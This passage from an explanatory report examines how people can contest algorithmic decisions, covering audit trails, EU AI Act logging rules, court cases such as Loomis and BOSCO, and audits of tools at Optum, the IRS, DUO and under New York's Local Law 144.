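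Growth in appeals is hard to attribute to any one reform. Appeals Centre Europe is free, uses a short online form and has published a guide to users' rights. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. But during that year it also began accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and user groups sent in many cases in the final month.

A decision maker can also reconsider before the appeal begins. User Rights first passes each complaint to the platform, and platforms corrected their decision at that stage in 35.8 per cent of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another, so the method depends on the platform's willingness to reconsider. It also requires someone to complain, unlike automatic review such as the physicians' second look in Texas. Arizona now requires clinicians to review every prior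 authorisation denial individually, according to Mondaq. Such a rule could help people who never appeal, if the reviewers have more time than Irene's official did.

Software may make appeals easier to file. TechTarget reports that AI tools already draft prior authorisation requests and handle multi-stage appeals. A hospital that can produce an appeal in minutes might challenge refusals it used to accept, including those of patients who would never have appealed themselves. It might also file many hopeless appeals, and insurers could respond by using software to reject them. TechTarget gives no figures on how often these appeals succeed.

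An agency could find out which kind of help works by offering it at random. Irene's agency could send the usual letter to half of the next 2,000 people it refuses because of mismatched earnings. The other half would get a letter that showed their recorded earnings and asked whether the figures were right, followed by a phone call from an adviser. The agency should then compare how many people in each half got their money rather than the reversal rates, because the reversal rate could fall even if the new letter and the call helped.

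## What records a person needs to challenge a decision

A letter showing Irene her recorded earnings would give her the most useful information in her file, because she can check it against her payslips. She would need other records to find other faults. Even if her recorded earnings were right, the refusal could be wrong because the program had used an outdated model or the official's screen had shown another claimant's score.

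### A full record of one decision

An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. One way to test it is to run the stored inputs through the stored model and check whether the score is the same. If Irene's data gave a score of 0.81 in April but 0.64 in November, the agency failed to store something that affected her score.

The table shows a hypothetical audit trail for her refusal. For each item, the last column gives an error that would be very hard to detect if the agency had not stored it.

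| Item | Entry in Irene's record | Error that could go undetected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Declared earnings £620. Payroll earnings £1,240, from two entries of £620, the second marked "correction" | The agency counted the same wages twice |
| Model version | Version 3.2, installed on 1 April | An update raised scores for people whose data had not changed |
| Threshold version | 0.7, in force since 10 January | Someone lowered the threshold without approval |
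| Output as displayed | "0.81, high risk, refuse", in a red box | The screen showed another claimant's score |
| What the official saw and did | Had the summary open for 70 seconds, did not open the payroll entries, clicked "refuse" | The official accepted the recommendation without checking it |
| Reasons | "Earnings do not match official records. High score." | The official refused the claim on a ground the law does not allow |
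| Times | Data copied 2 April, 23:10. Score 3 April, 02:14. Decision 3 April, 09:41 | The right figure arrived before the decision and nobody used it |
| Later corrections | 2 December: duplicate removed after tribunal ruling, old figure kept | The agency repaired the file and lost the evidence of what went wrong |

Some of these items are easy to store badly. A version number is useless if the contractor has deleted the model it refers to. The record also needs a copy of the payroll figures, not just a link to the database, because the link will show the corrected figures once someone fixes the database. An auditor would then see a refusal next to ordinary earnings, without the error that led to it. In Allegheny County, researchers could study the faulty child-welfare scores because they had both the scores that workers had seen and the data needed to recalculate them.

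The log of what the official did can prove that the official never opened the payroll entries, but it can't prove that an official who opened them read them. Written reasons have a similar weakness, since people may write down a better reason than the one they had. Still, a log showing 70 seconds on a summary page would help Irene argue that nobody had properly considered her claim, when she would otherwise have only the agency's word.

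### What the law requires organisations to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The article doesn't list what to record for most tools, but for remote identification tools it requires the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A benefits agency could plausibly claim to comply with a log showing that its program ran at 02:14 without a fault, even if the log left out an amount in the claimant's case, such as £1,240.

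Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the organisation using the tool to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the tool's purpose, which must be at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If a tribunal takes eight months to hear Irene's appeal, an agency that deletes its logs after six will have destroyed the evidence before the hearing. She could argue that a suitable period for a benefits tool must outlast the appeal. These duties will not apply to such tools until December 2027 at the earliest.

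The two articles also cover only logs that the AI system generates itself. The official's reasons and clicks may be in the agency's separate case-handling software, and the contractor may hold the model version. Neither article requires anyone to combine these records for a single decision or show them to the person affected. Irene would have to ask for her data under the GDPR or rely on a right to explanation. Article 26 does require an organisation to tell people when it uses one of the listed high-risk tools to help decide about them, but Irene's letter did not tell her that one was used.

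Under the US rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the person how to get them. It must also keep the application and the information it used for 25 months. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

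*Beyond Explanation* points out that the applicant still cannot test a reason such as "high debt-to-income ratio". Suppose she earns $5,000 a month and the lender's file shows debt payments of $2,000, a ratio of 40 per cent, which is above the lender's limit of 36 per cent. If $300 of those payments belong to someone else, her true ratio is 34 per cent and she should pass. The notice gives neither the ratio nor the limit, so even if she finds the false debt in her credit report, she cannot tell that it caused the rejection.

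### Software that shapes the record

An agency can store everything and still have a misleading record if its software limits what officials can write. Examiners who first decide disability benefit claims for the US Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT (Electronic Claims Analysis Tool). The program takes them through a five-step legal test screen by screen, then turns their answers into a standard explanation. If the claimant appeals, that explanation is a key part of the record that judges read.

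*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the agency reconfigured the eCAT software so that examiners could no longer base a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, even though the regulation had not changed. When a program blocks reasoning that the law permits, that reasoning will not appear in the explanation, and a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or was unable to use it.

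The change to eCAT may have been sensible, since its stated purpose was to stop examiners from using the rule by accident. Talbert does not show that anyone lost benefits because of the change. The effect was clearer when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk tool could make about detainees. A study that Talbert cites estimated that this cut releases by half.

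An audit trail should therefore also list the options that the official had. Suppose the refusal screen at Irene's agency offers only two reasons, "earnings mismatch" and "missing documents". An official who refused her mainly because of the score would have to choose the mismatch, and no later reader could tell that the stored reason was wrong. Talbert wants agencies to disclose which options their mandatory systems block and in what order they present the steps. An agency would also have to consider whether it needs to consult the public before changing such a system in a way that would substantially alter the available reasoning or the results. Disclosing the blocked options and the order of steps would take less work than publishing code, and lawyers would have learned about Rule 204.00 from it.

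### What 168 legal cases suggest about access

*Beyond Explanation*, by the independent researcher Matthew Stewart, covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them American. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some access to evidence (93 per cent) and one of the 11 in which they had none (9 per cent). A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. The one win without access came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

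Explanations made no visible difference to whether challengers won. Among those with access to evidence, 94 per cent won when the organisation had explained its decision in detail, and the same share did when it had explained nothing. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost. In six cases, people lost despite having full access to evidence about an online platform. Stewart attributes these losses to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

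Stewart concedes that the gap between 93 and 9 per cent almost certainly reflects selection effects, so it does not measure what access achieves. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and people may drop a case once the documents show nothing wrong.

Selection alone could produce a gap almost this large. Suppose 100 people have strong cases and 100 have weak ones, and judges order disclosure in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones. People with strong cases win 95 per cent of the time and people with weak ones 5 per cent, whether or not they get the records. Of the 100 people who got the records, 86 would win, compared with 14 of the 100 who didn't.

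The coding has problems too. Stewart coded every case alone and, on recoding 50 of them two weeks later, gave 47 the same access rating. That shows consistency, but a second person might have rated them differently. In borderline cases, challengers who made a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access, and those who made a general claim counted as having none. Specific claims are probably more likely to win anyway, so this rule itself would create part of the link between access and winning. The number of losses without access is 10, 12 or 13 in different parts of the paper. Three of those in the case list were claims against Uber and Lyft that failed because of arbitration, not a lack of evidence.

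The study suggests that people who go to court without evidence about the system hardly ever win. It doesn't show how many more would win if organisations handed over their records, and lawsuits are a poor guide to ordinary appeals like Irene's. The US Federal Trade Commission's credit-report study is better evidence about those, since about one in five participants had a report changed after seeing their own files.

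### Loomis, Houston and BOSCO

Stewart lists *State v. Loomis* as a case with no access, which is debatable. Eric Loomis had the COMPAS report with his risk scores, and he could check the answers and criminal record the scores were based on, so he could have found a conviction that was not his. But the developer of COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not see how the information was weighed or find a badly chosen weight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the chance to check the inputs was enough, though it required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret.

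In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas thought the district could be violating due process by using scores from a company's secret method to dismiss teachers. The teachers could not reproduce their scores, and the district did not check them. It had warned staff that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district's data, which could change everyone else's scores. The judge's proposed remedy was for the district to stop using the scores to dismiss people, which would let the company keep its method secret. When the case settled, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not check.

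Loomis's score depended on facts about himself, which he knew, whereas a Houston teacher's score depended on test results from across the district, which no teacher could have confirmed from memory. This partly justifies the different outcomes.

The fullest ruling on access to code comes from Spain, where the government gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. People apply through an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program provided by the ministry. BOSCO returns a green or red flag. Because the company has to follow the flag, BOSCO makes the decision rather than aiding it, and Spain's data protection authority has classified its results as automated decisions. When BOSCO finds someone ineligible, it gives no reason, and the applicant has no other way to learn one.

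Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked for the program's documents and source code. In 2019 the national transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overturned those decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the state to provide the code.

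The court held that an outsider needs BOSCO's code, not just a description of how it works, to check exactly whether the program's instructions match the legal conditions for the discount. It added that a fault in an automated system recurs in case after case, and that Spain had no independent body checking such programs.

The ruling gave Civio a right to the code but did not reverse any household's refusal. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio had already revealed serious errors in BOSCO in 2019, six years before it won access to the code. In court, it said that the program wrongly turned down widows and made large families give a form of consent that the rules did not require. People can therefore find some faults without the code. Civio's page lists the ruling as the latest step in the case and gives no findings from the code.

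### Which records each kind of evidence needs

The records a person needs depend on the error they are trying to prove. Irene would have gained little from source code, because the code was working as intended on a wrong figure. Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for a reversal, and the table lists what each would require.

| Evidence | Example | What the person needs |
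|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A bank's file includes a court debt belonging to another man with the applicant's name | The stored inputs and a way to rerun the model without the debt |
| Neglected fact | A program flags a student's essay as written by AI, but she has dated drafts and handwritten notes | A list of what the program considered and a reviewer who will read the drafts |
| Conflicting models | Three of ten equally good models would have approved the loan | The other models, or the data and settings needed to build them |

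A person challenging a decision based on a wrong input has to prove what the correct figure is and that it would have changed the result. For example, a loan applicant whose file wrongly includes a debt can get proof of the correct figure from the court that recorded the debt, but he needs the bank's model to show that the error changed the decision. If the model approves him without the debt, the bank can hardly object, because it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable.

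Rerunning the program can't help the student, because it has no field for drafts. She has to persuade a reviewer that the drafts matter, and the reviewer has to judge how much. Drafts require less from the vendor than other evidence does, but more from the reviewer, who needs time and the authority to disagree with the program.

Models that disagree about an applicant are the hardest evidence to get and the easiest to manipulate. A bank could pick ten models that all support its decision, while an applicant could keep searching until he found one that approved him. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore draw the models at random from those that perform well, without looking at the applicant's data. A small sample still tends to understate the disagreement. If equally good models split evenly on an applicant, the smaller side in a random sample of ten would average about 38 per cent.

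Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this where it gives them a right to contest a decision. The right to express a point of view could cover new facts, and the right to an explanation could cover trying out different inputs. The European court came close to the second reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though a company could still choose which changes to describe. The three kinds of evidence work best when the organisation wants to be accurate, and a contractor that earns money from refusals, as in the Medicare pilot, has less reason to welcome them.

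### Testing a system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes letting the affected person choose which changes to their data to test. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could enter up to 50 variations of their own data and see the score for each, but not the code or anyone else's data. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model used in the decision. If it had deleted that version, the reviewer would presume in the person's favour. Organisations would keep the necessary logs for three years, six times the minimum in the AI Act.

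In Stewart's invented example, Maria is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The hiring tool gives her 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She makes one change at a time:

| Change to Maria's application | New score | Above 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Older technical terms replaced with newer ones | 0.69 | Yes |
| "25 years" of experience reworded as "extensive" | 0.64 | Yes |
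| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |

An applicant could appeal if a change moved the score across the threshold or shifted their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The appeal would not automatically get Maria the job, but the employer would have to explain why the difference was legitimate, and someone independent would judge the explanation. An employer might reasonably defend the effect of the technical terms, because the newer ones describe different skills, but it would struggle to defend the effect of the name.

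Freiesleben and colleagues' objection to counterfactual explanations also applies here, because a high score for someone who graduated in 2011 does not prove that Maria's own score was wrong. But in a discrimination case, the tool's sensitivity to age or sex may itself be the wrong done to her, whether or not she was the best candidate. For data errors, the test can show that the error affected the result. If Irene could enter £620 and watch her score fall below 0.7, she could then use her payslips to prove that £620 was the correct figure.

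The test is weaker when a person made the decision. An employer could reply that the manager would have rejected Maria without the tool. Stewart answers that if the score had no influence, the employer should explain why it uses the tool. That is a fair question, but it doesn't settle her case, because a score can influence some decisions and not others. Judges in Dane County often agreed with recommendations they had not seen. Maria would also need the log of what the manager saw and did.

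The people in the paper's example are invented, and Stewart does not test whether letting people run such tests would help them win more appeals. Many would need help deciding which changes to test. Stewart suggests that systems run a standard set of tests on request and send people the results in plain language, which would make the process more like ordering a credit report. Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, about one for every 25 consumers with credit, and Stewart infers from this that the cost would be manageable. The figure may also mean that most people with something to dispute would not use a right to such tests.

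### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Companies object that access would expose their trade secrets. This objection is weak for many of the records in Irene's audit trail, because her earnings, the agency's threshold, the score on the screen and the official's reasons don't reveal how the contractor built its model. It is stronger for the code and the weights. In the BOSCO case, the government relied on its copyright in the program. Civio dismissed that as an excuse in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025). The Tribunal Supremo accepted that the copyright existed but found that public scrutiny mattered more. It suggested limiting any harm with a ban on sharing or reusing the code, or a duty of confidentiality.

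A private contractor could argue that its case differs from BOSCO, because the court gave weight to the state having created the program for public purposes and not competing in a market. Agencies have more bargaining power before they buy a tool than after, and they could refuse to sign a contract that did not let claimants test the model and auditors inspect it. If a vendor would not agree, the agency could still follow the approach in Houston, which is to let the vendor keep its secret but not use the score to take anything away from anyone.

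The Spanish government also warned that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and reach the personal data in connected databases, though the code Civio wanted contained no personal data itself. The court replied that this risk exists for any program, so treating it as a reason to refuse access without weighing the other interests would end access to public code altogether. It noted that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

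Privacy is a more serious problem for other records. An applicant who wants to know how a lender treated similar people would need information about those people. With longer logs, agencies also hold sensitive data for longer and monitor every click their staff make. An agency could reduce both problems by keeping full records until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal has ended, then keeping only a sample without names for auditors. That would still protect Irene better than a fixed six-month limit.

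People might also use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart calculates that 50 tests would explore less than 1 per cent of the possibilities for a typical tool with 10 to 50 inputs. This is reassuring for a complicated hiring tool but much less so for a fraud check that depends mainly on one number. Someone could find a cut-off between £0 and about £1,000 to the nearest pound in ten tests by halving the range each time. A dishonest claimant could then declare just enough income to avoid a flag.

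For this reason, Stewart would allow tests of fraud-detection tools only through licensed representatives or regulators. Organisations could also cheat by programming the test version to behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests, so regulators would need to run their own unannounced tests. Irene could not test the agency's program herself under these rules. But proving a known error takes only one test, with the corrected figure, so the agency could run that test for every claimant who sends in payslips without revealing its cut-offs.

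## Whether audits change the systems they examine

A test that uses the right earnings could settle Irene's own case, but the duplicate payroll entries would remain in the agency's database. An audit can find a fault like that, but someone then has to repair it, and an operator's promise to do so is weak evidence that anything changed. The best evidence is a second measurement, taken after the repair, of the live system or of the decisions people get from it.

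### A repair that worked in a test

Perhaps the best-known audit of a decision aid is of Impact Pro, an Optum program that predicts medical costs to pick patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for extra care. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

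Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Without the disparity, 46.5 per cent of the patients getting extra help would have been Black, rather than 17.7 per cent.

Doctors decided which patients joined the care programme, but their choices only slightly changed the share who were Black. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

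The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried having the program predict a mixture of health and cost, using the same data and training method. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

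The 84 per cent figure comes from a test and does not show that any patient got more care. Obermeyer and colleagues described adding the improvement to the product as a goal for a future round of development.

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's owner, on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online. They told it to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. The company's statement, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, welcomed the study's correct and undisputed finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost". Two senators also wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

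In written evidence to a Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) credited the senators' letters with "a great impact" but also wrote that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". Obermeyer was describing a family of similar products, so this does not settle whether Optum repaired Impact Pro. It suggests that a well-publicised audit, even with an easy repair available, was not enough to change the industry in more than four years.

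### Fewer tax audits of low earners, but no count by race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to help choose which tax returns to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined those choices using about 148 million returns and 780,000 tax audits, mainly for 2014. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race and the researchers had to infer it from names and neighbourhoods. They checked their method against people whose race they knew from other government records.

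Much of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. They did not owe more, and the gap appeared even among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

The main cause was what the IRS had chosen to look for. Suppose that Ana wrongly claims a child and gets $3,000 too much in credits. Ben hides business income, which gets him $2,000 too much in credits and saves him $7,000 in tax. A program designed to find overclaimed credits picks Ana first, while one designed to find all unpaid tax picks Ben, who owes three times as much.

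Elzayn and colleagues simulated two ways of choosing whom to audit, using nearly 72,000 audits of people the IRS had picked at random. These audits show what the IRS would have found among people its software did not pick. When the researchers looked for overclaimed credits, their simulated program audited Black claimants more often than others. When they looked for all unpaid tax, it audited Black claimants less often and found more money, but each audit cost more because checking a business's accounts takes longer than asking a parent by post for proof of where a child lives.

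The researchers had unusual access because one of them worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury. A first version of the study came out in January 2023. By May, IRS Commissioner Werfel had written to the Senate that the agency was "deeply concerned". In September, the IRS (2023) told the Senate that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially cut audits focused on the EITC and similar credits, and to publish the results of two pilots of new selection methods. It had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live.

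The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) later checked what had happened. The counts in the table come from TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and cover the IRS division that handles most EITC audits.

| Tax audits started | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EITC | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other | 64,526 | 160,107 |
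| Total | 248,133 | 246,628 |

EITC audits fell by 53 per cent in a year, which changed who received audit letters. But the division started nearly as many audits as before, and almost all the audits of individuals it had planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000. TIGTA thought the fall in EITC audits would help the IRS meet a Treasury instruction not to audit this group more. The division's totals give little support for that, because it seems to have mostly replaced audits of EITC claimants with audits of other people below the same threshold.

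Fewer EITC audits should also narrow the overall racial gap, without necessarily making the selection fairer. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 Black taxpayers got an EITC audit and 30 got another kind, and the figures for everyone else were 25 and 30, Black taxpayers would be audited 2.4 times as often (130 audits against 55). If the IRS then halved EITC audits in both groups and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall to 1.9 (80 against 42.5), but Black taxpayers would still get EITC audits at four times the rate of everyone else.

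The IRS could reduce that second ratio only by changing how it chose among claimants. It introduced a new scoring model for returns filed in 2024. According to an advisory subcommittee's letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), the IRS also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from each stream of work and now picks the most promising cases as they arrive. The fixed numbers did not account for differences between people who file early in the season and those who file late.

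In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet on whether these changes had narrowed the gap, and no target for narrowing it. The IRS wanted to wait until most of the audits had closed, but agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Until it publishes those figures, researchers can't compare the gap the study found with the gap after the changes.

The IRS has since lost much of the staff it needed to shift audits towards the rich. Its audit and collection workforce shrank by almost 10,000 from fiscal 2024 to January 2026, and it opened 26 per cent fewer audits of people earning over $400,000 in fiscal 2025 than the year before, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026). Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mostly on those two groups.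 The IRS is also using more AI to choose which returns to audit. This could lead to more of the cheap postal audits that low earners usually get, according to Sahadi (2026) in *What are your chances of being audited*.

### Checks that ended and errors that fell

A Dutch audit led to a more complete change. Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming it. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, to those in vocational courses and to those who lived near their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but in 2023 journalists reported that the people DUO accused were overwhelmingly from migrant backgrounds.

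The education minister stopped DUO from using the profile and commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. PwC concluded in 2024 that the checks had discriminated indirectly. DUO held no data on students' backgrounds, so a non-profit, Algorithm Audit, obtained figures from the national statistics office and confirmed the pattern. The government apologised. In November 2024 it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

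This went further than either American case for people who had already lost money. Students who had never appealed got repayments, whereas a taxpayer who lost a refund after an EITC audit in 2014 got nothing from the IRS's change of policy. The minister had the power to order all of it, and it is easier to stop using a profile than to fix it. The checks had been running for about eleven years by then.

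The closest thing to a comparison group comes from an older audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

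| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon (not named in first audit) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named in first audit) | Not tested | 22.5% |

By 2018, all three named companies made fewer of these errors than Amazon or Kairos, having started with error rates much like the ones those two still had. Publicity is a reasonable explanation. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they may also have improved, from an even worse start, so the figures don't quite support the claim, sometimes made, that named companies improved more than unnamed ones. The named companies also knew which photographs to expect, so part of their gain may not have carried over to other faces.

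The audit also measured only how well the products guessed a person's sex. Police use facial recognition to match a face to a name, and a company can improve at one task without improving at the other. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed sex.

### A law that requires audits and little else

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city department that enforces the law, described these main duties in testimony to the city council.

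The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although older discrimination laws still apply.

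For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices as job applicants would, about five months after the law took effect. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit.

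An employer also has a financial reason to decide it is not covered. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and a published ratio of 0.5 would help the plaintiff.

The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, posted by 31 organisations, including some that sell the tools. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios.

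Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9, which looks acceptable. But it leaves out another 60 applicants who did not give their race. If all 60 were Black, the actual ratio would be 0.56 if the tool rejected them all and 1.31 if it selected them all.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the rest, the figure drops to 28 per cent. In the example, 20 of the 60 would then be Black, and the lowest possible ratio would be (45 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.5, or 0.75. Neither percentage estimates how many tools discriminate, because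 a tool may have treated the missing applicants like everyone else, in which case the true ratio in the example would still be 0.9.

Other audits provided little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same product, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. The law also allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real applicants. At least one auditor assigned random scores to made-up applicants, and those scores could not provide any information about the tool.

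At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The earlier study, *Null Compliance*, found nearly all ratios above 0.8, but the results differ mostly because one figure counts audits and the other counts individual ratios. The 13 reports in *Null Compliance* contained 386 ratios, of which about 4 per cent were below 0.8, or roughly one per report. Both studies therefore suggest that the audits often found something worth investigating, though neither could show what employers did next.

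Yearly audits should show whether a tool improves. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 versions of 25 reports from 2023 and found 13. Some reused data from the period covered by the 2023 report, and many did not include whether the tool had changed. Employers or auditors often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

Some employers responded to the law by no longer using the tools at all, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This is the law's one visible effect, and it may or may not have left applicants better off. The law does not require employers to check their human recruiters for bias, so nobody will publish an impact ratio for whatever replaced the software.

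### What the city's inspectors missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received two complaints in that period. It checked 32 companies itself and found one possible violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies, figures that RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) also gives. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks.

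The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant would have to know that an employer used a tool, that the law covered it and that the audit was missing. Only the employer is likely to know the first two. *Null Compliance* notes that the law relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The 17 are only possible violations because proving one might require the employer's internal records.

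The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it gains if employers expect a crackdown. A Washington Legal Foundation briefing was still warning employers about the Comptroller's findings in August 2026. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better inspections would probably produce more published audits, but they would not make employers repair a tool with a low ratio, because Local Law 144 does not require it.

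### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An organisation that checks its own decisions avoids many of New York's problems, because it has the complete files and can correct a mistake before anyone is harmed. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where veterans can challenge refusals of disability benefits, checked its own decisions for nearly 15 years. A team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5 per cent of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo before the decision went out.

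The team reviewed drafts chosen at random, so later differences between reviewed and unreviewed cases would show the effect of the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board, or on how often the court overturned the decision. With so many cases, the study would probably have detected even a small effect.

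Ho and colleagues found the likely reason in the Board's internal records. The review team's findings also determined the Board's official accuracy rate, so every error the team reported made the Board look worse. The team applied a forgiving standard, and the Board reported that well over 90 per cent of its decisions were accurate, while the court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. Appealed cases are not typical, so both figures could have been right. But because the team flagged few drafts, its review could not have prevented many reversals.

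Suppose the court would send back 56 of every 1,000 decisions, and the reviewers flag 60 of them as drafts. If the reviewers do no better than chance at picking the ones the court would send back, they will flag about three of the 56. Even if the judges correct all three, the court will still send back 53. To do better, the reviewers would have to look for the errors the court looks for, and the Board would have to accept a lower accuracy rate for a while.

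Judges knew that the team might pick any draft, which may have made them more careful with all of them. The experiment could not detect any such benefit because it compared reviewed cases with unreviewed ones. The decisions also came from judges, not software, but the incentive would be the same at Irene's agency if its managers published the share of refusals that their own staff had found to be correct.

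### Access, publicity and power to compel

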